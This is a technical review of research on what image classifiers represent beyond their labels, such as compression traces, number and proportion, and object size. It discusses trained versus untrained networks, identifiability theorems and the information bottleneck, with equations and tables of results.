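There is good evidence that image generators can reproduce traces of compression. In *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) subtracted a smoothed version of each image from the original to isolate its fine detail, then averaged the results over 1,000 images from each generator. The averages for two generators trained on bedroom photographs, all compressed at quality 75, showed the 8-by-8 grid typical of JPEG files. The grid did not appear when the same two kinds of generator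 were trained on ImageNet, whose images barely show it on average.

Stable Diffusion was trained on web images, which were much more varied than the bedrooms. It might still reproduce the grid despite Corvi and colleagues' ImageNet result, because an average over many images could hide traces that appear only for some subjects. *Blind Inverse Problem Solving Made Easy by Text-to-Image Latent Diffusion* (2024) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.4 can generate images with the effects of JPEG compression. In the paper's experiments, the model also restored heavily compressed photographs while being guided away from defects described in words. Restoration was noticeably worse without those descriptions, which suggests that the model associates some words with compression.

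None of this shows that the traces in the team's generated images differed between classes. One could test this directly by removing the recognizable content from those images and training a classifier to predict the class from the fine detail that remains. Even if the classifier succeeded, the traces might not be the reason, because a bird's feathers and a kitchen's tiles also differ in fine detail.

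Rendered images would avoid the problem because a 3D engine can produce images that have never been compressed. Researchers could save one set with a single JPEG setting, another with random settings and a third with settings linked to the object's category, then train the same architecture on each. If a probe decoded compression better after training with one setting than after training with random ones, independent variation would have made the network more invariant. The comparison would also need an untrained baseline.

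## Number and proportion: what is already present before training

Most vision models are not trained to predict how many objects are in a photograph, since the label "donut" is the same for one donut or six. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a convolutional network to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, then showed it images of between 1 and 30 dots. Many units in its last convolutional layer responded most strongly to one particular number of dots, and more weakly the further the number of dots was from that number. Some neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex respond in the same way.

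More dots usually cover a larger area, so a unit that seems to respond to number may really respond to area. Nasr and colleagues therefore used three kinds of images. In one, the dots were about the same size. In another, their total area and density stayed constant. In the third, their shapes varied but the outline around the whole group did not. They counted a unit as number-selective if an analysis of variance showed an effect of number on its response (p < 0.01) but no effect of the kind of image and no interaction between the two. Of the layer's 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) met this criterion. A small network that read only these units judged whether two images had the same number of dots with 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Nasr and colleagues concluded that exposure to natural images could produce selectivity for number as a by-product.

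They had not tested the network before training. In *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Gwangsu Kim and colleagues tested networks with random weights and found number-selective units in them too. According to their university's account, *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (KAIST Breakthroughs, 2021), these units allowed an untrained network to compare numbers even when the total area or the size of the dots pointed to the wrong answer.

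The tuning came from earlier units whose responses only rose or only fell as the number of dots increased. For example, if one unit's response to n dots is √n and another's is 4 − n/8, a later unit that adds them responds most strongly to 16 dots, though neither input peaks there. Random weights produce many such combinations.

Given the 2021 result, finding number-selective units in a trained network does not show that training produced them. They may have been present before training, like the color information that probes could read from an untrained AlexNet. Training could still have changed how well the network represents number, but the 2019 study did not make the comparison needed to find out.

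### Why counting selective units is unreliable

*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) argues that the selective units appeared because too few test images were used. Nasr and colleagues had used seven images for each combination of number and image type. With 20, the share of selective units in the object-recognition network fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. In a randomly initialized network, 12.8% of units counted as selective on the original seven-image test, more than in the trained network. Zhang and Wu concluded that the test was flawed, whereas Kim and colleagues interpreted similar units as evidence of a number sense that needs no learning.

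Chance alone does not convincingly explain the 9.6%. If no unit responded to number and the test's assumptions held, only about 1% of units would have shown an effect of number. The requirement that the kind of image have no significant effect is the weaker part of the criterion. A small test can easily miss such an effect, while a larger one will detect even a slight dependence on dot size and disqualify the unit. The fall to zero therefore shows that the units' responses depended on the kind of image, but they may still have depended on number too.

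When Zhang and Wu trained the same architecture to classify the number of dots, about 60% of its units still passed the larger test, which used 100 images per combination. That network was 95.6% accurate on familiar kinds of dots but only 64.2% accurate when the dots varied 50% more in size.

A network can also represent number well with almost no number-selective units. Brandes, Groot and Alhama, in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (2025), trained networks on rendered images of everyday objects and tested them on 16,000 images. Only 0.39% of units were selective for number in the network trained on object categories, and 0.05% in the one trained on number. Yet the number network scored 0.64 at classifying 16 different numbers, where guessing would score about 0.06. Brandes and colleagues suggest that number is encoded in patterns across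 many units.

Brandes and colleagues decoded number poorly from their object network. In *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024) had more success with photorealistic images, and they decoded number better after leaving out the selective units. Brandes and colleagues point out that this earlier study used six widely spaced numbers, while theirs used 16 close ones, so their network may have failed because the task was harder.

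### When count and proportion disagree

*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared trained and untrained networks. Its main test images contained white and black dots and varied in two quantities, the total number of dots (N, from 1 to 30) and the proportion that were white (P). The 18,000 images covered all 495 possible combinations of white and black counts, with controls for dot size, total area and the extent of the group.

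They gave the same images to twelve architectures, including AlexNet, ResNet-50 and several vision transformers, both with random weights and after training on ImageNet. None of the training labels specified number or proportion. The AlexNet results are averages over 20 networks in each state:

| Measure | Chance | Untrained AlexNet | Pretrained AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units selective for number | – | 7.7% | 5.7% |
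| Which of two images has more dots | 50% | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| Exact number, 1 to 30 | 3.3% | 21.4% | 29.2% |
| Proportion, in seven steps | 14.3% | 69.2% | 82.9% |
| Which image has the higher proportion of white dots, when it also has more white dots | 50% | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| The same, when it has fewer white dots | 50% | 49.9% | 60.6% |

Pretraining made almost no difference to the basic comparison of number, which used white dots on a black background. In seven other color schemes, the untrained network still scored at least 79.5%. Pretraining made a larger difference to decoding exact values, but the untrained network's margin over chance was already about 70% of the pretrained network's for number and 80% for proportion.

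The test in the last row came from research on children. Hamamouche and Cordes (2023) found that younger children do little better than guessing at comparing proportions when the wrong answer has more of the items being counted, while older children do better. For example, four white dots out of six is a higher proportion than six out of twelve, but the second image has more white dots. On pairs like this, the untrained AlexNet scored no better than chance.

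A chance score here does not mean that the untrained network lacked information about proportion. With less restricted pairs, a linear readout picked the higher proportion 90.0% of the time from the untrained network and 90.3% from the pretrained one. A simple model shows how the conflict score could still fall to 50%. Let p be the strength of the evidence from proportion and w the pull of the white-dot count, and suppose

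z(accuracy when they agree) = p + w
z(accuracy when they conflict) = p − w

where z converts an accuracy into standard deviations of a normal distribution. For the untrained AlexNet, p and w both come to 0.37, so they cancel when they conflict. For the pretrained one, p is 0.54 and w is 0.27. On this model, training strengthened the evidence from proportion and also made the readout less susceptible to the count.

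All twelve architectures did better on these conflict pairs after pretraining, and ten reached at least 74%. But untrained architectures differed in the basic comparison. In a version that used all of a layer's activations, untrained AlexNet picked the larger number 93.2% of the time, while untrained EfficientNet-B0 did so only 58.9% of the time. Training raised EfficientNet-B0's score to 96.0%. How much information about number an untrained network preserves therefore seems to depend heavily on its architecture.

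Some of these untrained scores may be too low. Cho and colleagues used the same settings for every readout and did not rescale the activations, which could lower the scores of untrained networks whose activations vary little, as a fixed ridge penalty did with DINOv3. One untrained transformer scored exactly 50.0% on both conflicting and agreeing pairs, as would a classifier that always gave the same answer.

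### The angle and the overlap

To explain the improvement, Cho and colleagues measured how the networks arranged the two quantities. They averaged the activations for all images with the same number of dots, whatever their proportion, which gave 30 average responses. They then used principal components analysis to find the directions along which these averages change most with number, and did the same for the seven levels of proportion. In AlexNet they kept one direction for number, u, and two for proportion, which span a plane. In the other architectures they kept two directions for each quantity.

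The angle θ between u and the closest direction in the proportion plane satisfies

cos θ = ‖Vᵀu‖

where u has length 1 and the columns of V are two perpendicular unit vectors spanning the plane. At 0°, the number direction lies inside the plane, and at 90° the two are perpendicular. The angle is thus related to factorization, which also asks whether two variables have separate directions.

The overlap measures how much the responses to different combinations of number and proportion resemble each other. Cho and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the responses for each of the 495 combinations, within the space that the number and proportion directions span. They then calculated an overlap for every pair of distributions and averaged the results. In one dimension, for two distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, the formula reduces to

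overlap = exp(−d² / 8σ²)

Identical distributions score 1. If the means are two standard deviations apart the overlap is 0.61, and at four standard deviations it is 0.14.

Pretraining increased AlexNet's angle from 5.8° to 31.6° and reduced its overlap from 0.282 to 0.083. The angle rose and the overlap fell in all twelve architectures, though by very different amounts. PoolFormer's angle rose from 1.7° to 39.8°, while the angle in one transformer trained on images and text rose only from 18.1° to 18.8°. Neither measure depends on the overall scale of the activations, so the problem with the readouts doesn't affect these results. In AlexNet, the change also appeared under each of the three controls for the dots' size, area and extent.

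A larger angle does not necessarily mean that a network has developed an abstract representation of number. Suppose each white dot moves the activations by an amount a in one direction, and each black dot moves them by b in a perpendicular direction. Averaging over proportion gives a number direction of (a, b), and averaging over number gives a proportion direction of (a, −b). The angle between them satisfies

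cos θ = (a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

If the network responds equally to both colors, the angle is 90°. If b is a tenth of a, the angle is about 11°. Training could therefore increase the angle simply by making the network respond more evenly to white and black dots.

### Editing the activations

Cho and colleagues then changed the angle and the overlap in twelve pretrained networks without altering the images or the weights. To change the angle, they smoothly deformed the activations within the space for number and proportion, in steps of 5° up to 15° in either direction, while keeping the overlap nearly constant. To change the overlap, they moved each response toward or away from the average for its combination of number and proportion, which left the averages, and therefore the angle, unchanged.

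After each edit, they fitted new linear classifiers for number and proportion and measured their accuracy. To measure how much each classifier depended on the other quantity's directions, they removed the variation along the proportion directions and recorded how much the number classifier's error increased when it was not refitted. They then repeated the test with number and proportion swapped.

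Increasing the angle reduced this damage but hardly changed accuracy. Increasing the overlap lowered accuracy and increased the damage. The difference makes sense because a refitted classifier can compensate for a change of angle by choosing new weights, but it can't separate responses that overlap. A classifier with fixed weights can't compensate when directions it relies on are removed. In AlexNet, removing the proportion plane leaves a share sin²θ of the variance due to number along u, which is about 1% in the untrained network (θ = 5.8°) and 27% in the pretrained network (θ = 31.6°).

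The actual damage to AlexNet's number readout fell less than those figures might suggest, from 3.22 steps of number before training to 1.97 after it. The damage to its proportion readout rose slightly, from 0.26 to 0.34 steps. In another test, Cho and colleagues trained a readout to compare proportions in images with up to 15 dots and tested it on images with more, or the reverse. Pretraining lowered the average accuracy in six of the twelve architectures. In the equivalent test for number, across low and high proportions, pretraining improved accuracy in eleven.

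The edits show that these two properties of the activations affect what a linear readout can do, which is close to a mathematical certainty for overlap. They don't show that the networks themselves use number or proportion. Cho and colleagues used their own classifiers and did not test whether the edits changed the object categories the networks predicted.

### Training without labels, without photographs and with the wrong labels

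Cho and colleagues trained AlexNet in eight other ways to find out what the change depends on. One was a "developmental visual diet", in which the training photographs gradually became sharper and gained contrast and color, as an infant's vision does. SimCLR trains a network to match altered copies of an image, and RotNet trains it to tell how far an image has been turned. Neither uses category labels. The researchers also ran SimCLR on four sets of computer-generated images, from random noise to complex patterns produced by small graphics programs called shaders. The last two columns give the accuracy of comparing proportions when the white-dot count agrees or conflicts:

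| AlexNet's training | Angle | Overlap | Count agrees | Count conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8° | 0.282 | 76.9% | 49.9% |
| ImageNet, correct labels | 31.6° | 0.083 | 78.9% | 60.6% |
| ImageNet, shuffled labels | 1.8° | 0.565 | 54.6% | 59.3% |
| ImageNet, developmental diet | 51.9° | 0.084 | 78.9% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet, SimCLR | 46.8° | 0.065 | 82.8% | 61.6% |
| ImageNet, RotNet | 32.6° | 0.102 | 74.8% | 52.6% |
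| Noise, SimCLR | 1.6° | 0.561 | 52.3% | 72.5% |
| Gratings, SimCLR | 35.5° | 0.211 | 70.5% | 65.9% |
| Images with natural statistics, SimCLR | 39.9° | 0.062 | 84.4% | 65.9% |
| Shader patterns, SimCLR | 58.3° | 0.052 | 82.9% | 59.6% |

SimCLR and RotNet both separated number from proportion, so category labels are not necessary for this separation. *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (2025) found that a generative model trained without number labels represented number about as well as a version trained to estimate it. When the model's capacity was severely limited, only a few units still correlated with number, and their encoding of number generalized less well to new images.

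Training on the shader patterns produced the largest angle and the smallest overlap, so a network does not need to see natural photographs to separate the two quantities. The choice of images still matters, because training on noise left the quantities less separate than they were before training.

Shuffled labels had a similar effect. Cho and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels of the ordinary training photographs and kept them fixed during training, so the network could reduce its training error only by memorizing. Its angle fell below the untrained network's and its overlap doubled. When they shuffled a smaller share of the labels, the angle was larger and the overlap smaller. These results count against Nasr and colleagues' suggestion that exposure to natural images is enough, at least for separating number from proportion. Similarly, Mehta and Bonner found that networks trained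 on labels based on brightness and contrast matched the brain less well than untrained networks.

The conflict scores do not follow the geometry closely. The noise network had the best score on conflicting pairs but one of the worst on agreeing pairs, and its number classifier made larger errors than always guessing the middle value would. Cho and colleagues do not know why its conflict score was so high. Its readout may have favored images with fewer white dots, which is correct on every conflicting pair and wrong on every agreeing one. A high conflict score is therefore good evidence of a better representation of proportion only if the score on agreeing pairs is also high.

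### Variation in number was never removed

The untrained baselines separate the effect of training from carry-over, but they do not test facilitation. None of Cho and colleagues' training conditions removed only the variation in number from the natural photographs, and the synthetic images changed almost everything at once. The shuffled-label networks do show that such variation is not sufficient, because they were trained on the same photographs as the ordinary networks but separated the two quantities less well.

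It is still unclear whether a network needs training images with different numbers of objects to learn to separate number from proportion. Training on gratings, which contain no separate objects to count, increased the angle slightly more than ordinary ImageNet training did, which might suggest that such images are unnecessary. But gratings can differ in their number of stripes, and the overlap after this training was still more than twice as high as after training on photographs.

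Learning categories could also make number easier to read. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Visual number sense for real-world scenes*, gave a trained AlexNet mosaics of one to seven ImageNet pictures. The average activation of its 1,000 category units, relative to the strongest, rose with the number of pictures, but this did not happen in an untrained AlexNet. A likely reason is that each extra picture partly activates the units for more categories. This could happen even if every training photograph had contained a single object.

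Researchers could run a variability ablation by training one network on rendered scenes with one to 30 objects and another on rendered scenes that always have 15. Both sets of scenes would have the same object categories and the same total area covered by objects. The researchers would then compare the angle, the overlap and the decodability of number across these two networks and an untrained one, using the same test images.

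## Why predicting one variable may require, permit or erase another

A network that estimates an object's distance from a single image may need to represent the object's size, even though size is not among its labels. In other tasks, the training loss may be equally low whether the network keeps a non-target variable or drops it. According to some theories, training removes whatever the labels do not depend on. All three ideas have some mathematical support, and they apply to different tasks and layers.

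### True size and distance

The width of an object's image is proportional to its true size divided by its distance. If a is this apparent size, s the true size and d the distance, then with suitable units

log a = log s − log d

Suppose log s and log d are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 0.25. The variance of log a is then 0.5, and its covariance with log d is −0.25. A network that knows only the apparent size can predict log distance with an R² of

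(−0.25)² / (0.5 × 0.25) = 0.5

A network that represents both true size (s) and apparent size (a) can calculate log distance (log d) as log s − log a, which gives an R² of 1. But if every object has the same true size, apparent size alone gives an R² of 1, and the network gains nothing by representing true size. The non-target variable is therefore worth representing only if it varies, as facilitation predicts.

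True size is independent of distance in this example, so knowing an object's true size alone does not help predict its distance. It helps only in combination with apparent size. A variable can therefore be uncorrelated with the labels and still be necessary for predicting them.

An image does not show true size directly, so the network has to infer it, for instance by recognizing the kind of object. If category accounts for a share k of the variance in log size, the best R² for log distance is

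0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25(1 − k)) = 1 / (2 − k)

This is 0.5 when category is unrelated to size and 0.83 when category accounts for 80% of the variance in size. In the second case, representing category would help a network predict distance.

That reason mostly does not apply to the rendered objects, because Xie and colleagues scaled every object to the same length along its longer axis. Their distance networks still represented category better when it varied, so true length can't be the explanation.

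Recognizing the kind of object could still have helped a network estimate distance even if all objects were equally long, because apparent length also depends on shape and pose. A thin rod at an angle φ to the line of sight appears only sin φ times as long as it would side-on. At 30 degrees it looks half as long, so a network that ignored its pose would judge it to be twice as far away as it is. If all directions are equally likely, the variance of log sin φ is about 0.18, and apparent length would predict log distance with an R² of only 0.25/(0.25 + 0.18), or 0.58. For a ball, which looks the same from every side, the R² would be 1. Turning a rod does not change its apparent thickness, so a network that recognized the kind of rod, and so knew its thickness, could still recover the distance.

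A similar argument may explain a result that Xie and colleagues found less intuitive, that networks trained on position also represented category better when it varied. They recorded position in scene coordinates, not image coordinates. An object z metres in front of the camera and x metres to the side of its axis appears at a horizontal image position proportional to x/z. An object five metres ahead and one metre to the side therefore appears in the same place as an object ten metres ahead and two metres to the side. The network needs the distance to estimate x, and it may need the object's shape to estimate the distance.

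There is much less geometric reason for a network trained to predict distance to represent position, because an object's apparent size barely depends on how far it is to the side. Yet Xie and colleagues found facilitation in this case too, perhaps because the network has to locate the object before it can estimate its distance.

Researchers could test the argument from size by training networks to estimate distance on three sets of rendered images. In the first set, all objects would be the same size. In the second, each category would have its own typical size. In the third, sizes would vary as much as in the second, but independently of category. If networks represent category because it helps them estimate distance, they should represent it best after training on the second set.

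The argument applies only to the layers that do the calculation. Once a layer has computed log d, later layers can drop s and a. If the final activations contained only log d, a probe for true size would score 0, because size and distance are independent. One would therefore expect to find a needed variable in the intermediate layers but not at the output.

### Why class labels can reveal more than the class

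A network trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, reaches its lowest loss only when its output probabilities match the true ones. Those probabilities can differ between images of the same class. For example, a wide, shallow mug is more likely than a tall one to be labeled a bowl, so the network's output should give "bowl" a higher probability for the wide mug.

In a simple case, each class is a normally distributed cloud in the space of latent variables, with variance σ² in every direction. If z holds the latent variables of an image, v₁ and v₂ are the centers of two equally common classes, and both centers are equally far from the origin, then

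log [P(1 | z) / P(2 | z)] = (v₁ − v₂) · z / σ²

The log odds are a linear function of z, and the network computes them as a linear function of its final activations. The component of z along v₁ − v₂ must therefore be linearly readable from those activations. Adding a class can make another direction readable. With d latent variables and at least d + 1 classes whose centers are spread out enough, the log odds determine all of z.

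Reizinger and colleagues use the same reasoning, with z on the surface of a sphere, to prove that a classifier's final activations are a linear function of the latent variables. Their proof assumes clustered classes and the lowest possible loss. It also assumes that all classes are equally common and equally concentrated, and that the image determines z completely.

In simulations that met the assumptions about the data, recovery depended strongly on the number of latent variables and on how tightly the classes were concentrated. These results are for 100 classes:

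| Latent variables | Concentration of each class | R² of linear recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.972 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.821 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.655 |

The last row matters most for real images. Tightly concentrated classes hardly overlap, so the correct probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1, and a network can come close to the lowest loss with a rough representation of z. Xie and colleagues' rendered objects are an extreme case, because every image has one definite category. If the image determines the category, the log odds are infinite and no finite weights can match them, so the theorem does not apply.

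Mislabeled images did much less harm. Recovery hardly fell when Reizinger and colleagues replaced up to 80% of the labels at random, because the remaining correct labels still favored the right classes. It fell substantially when they replaced all the labels. This is consistent with Cho and colleagues' finding that networks trained on fully shuffled labels separated number from proportion less well than untrained networks.

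Reizinger and colleagues also tested the theorem on DisLib, a collection of image sets with known latent variables. Probes fitted to ResNet-18, a convolutional network, did much better than probes fitted to raw pixels, but a three-layer fully connected network could also produce large gains. On images of cars, the correlation between the probes' predictions and the true camera elevation was 0.15 for pixels, 0.87 for the fully connected network and 0.78 for ResNet-18. On photographs of real objects from the MPI 3D set, the correlations for vertical position were 0.44, 0.54 and 0.71, in the same order.

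These results are better than the theorem can explain. The latent variables in datasets such as dSprites vary independently, so every shape appears at every position and the class centers do not differ in position. dSprites also has only three shapes, too few to determine its other variables. The networks evidently represented position for a reason the theorem does not cover, such as information carried over from the input or a need to locate the shape.

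Reizinger and colleagues tested ordinary photographs using ImageNet-X, in which people had marked how each image differs from what is typical, for instance by being unusually dark. They trained linear classifiers to decode 17 such factors from a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet labels. They balanced the examples so that guessing would score 50%, and because they ran 85 tests, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below about 0.0006. Most factors were decodable from the trained networks, but some, including whether an image was unusually dark or bright, were also decodable from the pixels or from untrained networks. The factors are also people's judgments, which may not match the variables that generated the photographs.

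### What the loss leaves free

Reizinger and colleagues' theorem requires the classes to differ along every latent variable. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, also considered labels that depend on only some of them. They write the true class probabilities as

P(y | z) = softmax(W\*z)

where softmax converts a list of scores into probabilities, and each entry of the matrix W\* gives the effect of one latent variable on the score of one class. If a variable does not affect the label once the others are known, its column of W\* contains only zeros.

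Let h(z) be the final activations and U the weights that convert them into class scores. Zhou and Klindt proved that if the final layer has enough units and the network reaches the lowest possible loss, then

h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W\* and Uν(z) = 0

The first part, Az, is linear and contains exactly the combinations of latent variables that change the label probabilities. The second part, ν(z), lies in directions that do not affect the output of U, so it can be any continuous function of the latent variables, including zero.

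Now suppose that category depends on a latent variable c, and position p has no effect on it. Position then drops out of Az and can appear only in ν. If the classifier uses only the first of two units, all of these activations give the same loss:

| First unit | Second unit | Linear probe for position |
|---|---|---|
| 3c | 0 | Fails |
| 3c | 0.5p | Succeeds |
| 3c | c × p | Fails if c and p are independent with means of 0 |

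The theorem therefore allows a layer to be invariant to position, or to represent it linearly or nonlinearly. It rules out a network whose only unit is 3c + 0.5p, as in representation B, because moving the object would change the class probabilities. The layer can encode position only in directions that the classifier does not use.

A network's final layer usually has ample room for variables that its output doesn't use. ResNet-18's final pooled layer has 512 units, and a classifier for 117 categories can use at most 117 directions, which leaves at least 395 free. A network that estimates distance has one output, which leaves 511 free. The theorem covers classification, not distance estimation, but the free directions are counted in the same way.

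If the layer has exactly as many units as there are relevant directions, ν must be zero and the network's final activations must be invariant to position. Zhou and Klindt proved that with fewer units, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. In simulations where the labels depended on eight directions, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one when the layer had two, four or six units. With eight or ten units, both encoders matched the true probabilities almost perfectly.

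Since the classification loss does not determine ν, other parts of training have to. One possibility is a penalty on large activations. The two parts of h are perpendicular, so

‖h(z)‖² = ‖Az‖² + ‖ν(z)‖²

and the penalty is lowest when ν is zero. Even a weak penalty could therefore make a network invariant to a variable that the loss alone would have allowed it to keep. Without a penalty, ν may depend mostly on the architecture and the initial weights, which is one way for carry-over to survive training.

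Zhou and Klindt also showed that a linear probe can miss variables that do affect the labels. In their simulations, the labels depended on only n′ combinations of n latent variables, and a linear probe's average R² across all the latent variables was only about n′/n. When most latent variables were zero in any one example, a method that looks for such sparse solutions recovered nearly everything. The proof requires every variable to affect at least one of the combinations, so the method can't recover a variable that is absent from all of them.

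### Correlation with and without extra information

A correlated variable must appear in Az only if it provides information about the label that the network can't get from the rest of the image. The compression experiments, in which each ImageNet class had its own JPEG setting with probability p and a random one otherwise, show how this works. If an image has the setting assigned to one class and not to another, the odds in favor of the first class increase by a factor of

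(1 + 21p) / (1 − p)

which is 1 when p is 0, 3.4 when p is 0.1 and 23 when p is 0.5. The content of an ImageNet photograph often leaves some doubt about its class, so the best possible network would use compression whenever p was above 0. It would then have to represent compression in the part of its activations that the classifier uses.

When p is 0, the factor is 1 and compression can appear only in ν. The trained network's near-chance score is consistent with the theorem but does not follow from it, because a network that still represented compression could have had the same loss.

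By contrast, when shape always determined the label in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, color added no further information, however strongly it correlated with the label. The theorem therefore does not require the network to represent color. This is compatible with the low decodability of color they found.

### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is a theory of what a representation should discard. Let X be the image, Y the label and T the activations. The best representation is the one that maximizes

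I(T; Y) − β I(T; X)

where I is mutual information and β sets the cost of keeping information about the image. Information that helps predict the label is worth its cost, and everything else is not.

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, connected this kind of compression to invariance. Suppose a variable N affects the image but is independent of the label, and T keeps all the information that the image contains about the label. T must then hold at least I(X; Y) bits about the label, and only the remainder of its information can concern N:

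I(T; N) ≤ I(T; X) − I(X; Y)

For example, suppose the image contains 3 bits about the label and the activations hold 5 bits about the image. The activations can then hold at most 2 bits about N. If they hold only the 3 bits about the label, they must be invariant to N.

This inequality shows what compression would do, but not that ordinary training compresses anything. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, argued that it does. As *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) describes, they trained a small network whose units used tanh, a function that flattens out at −1 and 1. After each pass through the data, they estimated how much information the activations carried about the input and about the label. Both amounts rose at first. In a longer second phase, the information about the input fell, although nothing in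 the loss rewarded this. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed this compression explained why deep networks perform well on new data.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed each part of this account. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), they found compression in networks whose units flatten out at both ends, such as tanh, but not in networks whose units are linear or flatten out at only one end. ReLU, the max(0, x) operation that most vision networks use, flattens out at only one end, and ReLU networks performed well without compressing. Compression also appeared when every training step used the full dataset, so it did not come from the randomness of training on small batches.

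The difference comes partly from how researchers estimate information. Suppose they sort a tanh unit's activations into 16 equal bins. If the activations are spread evenly, the bin gives 4 bits of information. As the weights grow during training, tanh pushes nearly all the activations toward −1 or 1, and the estimate falls to about 1 bit. But tanh never gives two different inputs the same output, so the exact activations still contain all the information they did before. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the compression in tanh networks to randomness researchers added to make the measurement, not to a real loss of information.

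The dispute continued because better estimates also disagreed. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adjusted the measurement to the range of each network's activations and found compression even without units whose output flattens out. The amount varied greatly between networks that differed only in their initial weights. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in any layer, even with tanh. Shwartz-Ziv himself, with Alex Alemi, found none in a type of infinitely wide network where the information is easier to calculate, as *Information Bottleneck* (2021) notes.

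Most of this argument is about the total information in a layer, not information about a particular non-target variable. A network could discard information about how an image was compressed while gaining information about something else. Saxe and colleagues found that when only part of the input mattered for the task, the hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant part, even though their total information about the input could keep rising. This loss happened while the network was learning the task, not in a later phase. Evidence against a general compression phase is therefore not evidence against the erasure of particular variables.

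Chelombiev and colleagues also found that L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, greatly increased compression. This fits the calculation for ν, in which a penalty removes what the classification loss does not constrain, although that penalty applies to activations rather than weights.

### Withheld variables in two architectures

*Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2025) measured erasure one variable at a time. It trained an image encoder together with a second encoder that received a list of the image's properties, such as the object's shape and color. The training loss favored similar activations for an image and its own list and different activations for mismatched images and lists, much as CLIP's loss does for images and captions.

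The researchers then left one property off every list. It still varied in the images, but it could no longer help to match them with their lists. A linear classifier tried to recover the missing property from the image encoder's activations. The score is the percentage of uncertainty about the property that the classifier removed, so complete erasure would give 0:

| Images and withheld property | ResNet-20 | Vision transformer |
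|---|---|---|
| dSprites, location | 16.1 | 2.8 |
| dSprites, shape | 77.1 | 64.9 |
| dSprites, size | 66.3 | 30.7 |
| MPI 3D, size | 37.8 | 20.8 |
| MPI 3D, object color | 68.8 | 63.5 |
| Shapes 3D, location | 8.5 | 1.1 |
| Shapes 3D, object color | 54.1 | 53.5 |

Neither architecture removed everything, but the transformer removed much more information about location than the convolutional network did. Both kept about the same amount of information about color. A theory based only on the relation between a variable and the training signal can't explain why the architectures differed on location, because that relation was the same for both.

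Deeper encoders and those trained with a higher temperature tended to keep less of the withheld property. A higher temperature makes the loss less sensitive to small differences in similarity. Almudévar and colleagues then added a penalty, derived from the information bottleneck, on differences between the activations for an image and those for its list. With a fixed temperature, larger penalties removed more of the withheld information, but also some information about the listed properties. When training could also adjust the temperature, the temperature fell as the penalty rose, and the largest penalties left about as much withheld information as no penalty.

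The experiment did not include encoders with random weights, so a score of 54 for color could be what remained of a higher initial score. Color was perfectly decodable from Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks. The experiment also did not include comparison encoders trained on images in which the withheld property was constant. The results show that erasure was incomplete, but not whether variation in a property caused the encoders to lose it.

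### Predictions for different kinds of variable

The theories disagree most about variables that do not help to predict the target. The first column below gives the relation between the non-target variable and the target, and the last two columns concern only the layer that the classifier reads:

| Relation to the target | If networks represent what the computation needs | Identifiability theorems | Information bottleneck |
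|---|---|---|---|
| Independent but needed, like true size for distance | Represented in intermediate layers when it varies | No constraint | Removed |
| Correlated and adds information, like compression linked to class | Represented | Linearly decodable | Kept |
| Correlated but redundant, like color when shape determines the label | No need to represent it | No constraint | Kept only as far as the label reveals it |
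| Independent and not needed, like random compression | No prediction | No constraint | Removed |

The theorem's entries in the table assume that training finds the best possible network, and real training may not. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with lists of digits, the correct probabilities depended on both the easy and the hard variable, so the theorem would have required both to be linearly decodable from the final layer. Yet when the network relied on the easy variable, probes could not reliably decode the hard one. However, the theorem also assumes unlimited data, and this network was trained on only 256 examples.

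The assumption that the image determines the latent variables can also fail. For example, a round bowl looks the same however far it is turned about its axis, so the image doesn't show its rotation. Rotation also causes a problem because 0 and 360 degrees are the same orientation. Reizinger and colleagues left such variables out of their DisLib tests because a network may represent them along a curve instead of a straight line. Xie and colleagues avoided the problem by using the sine and cosine of each angle as training labels.

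A larger gap is that the theorems describe only the final activations, while Xie and colleagues found most of the facilitation in earlier layers. Those layers may contain much information that the final layer lacks, so a proof that the final layer can ignore position does not establish what happens to position earlier in the network.

The theorems would allow the late shift toward position invariance in Xie and colleagues' category networks, but they do not predict it. If a bias toward small weights or activations contributes to the shift, training the same networks with a stronger penalty on the size of those weights or activations should make position harder to decode from the last two layers and have less effect on the intermediate layers.
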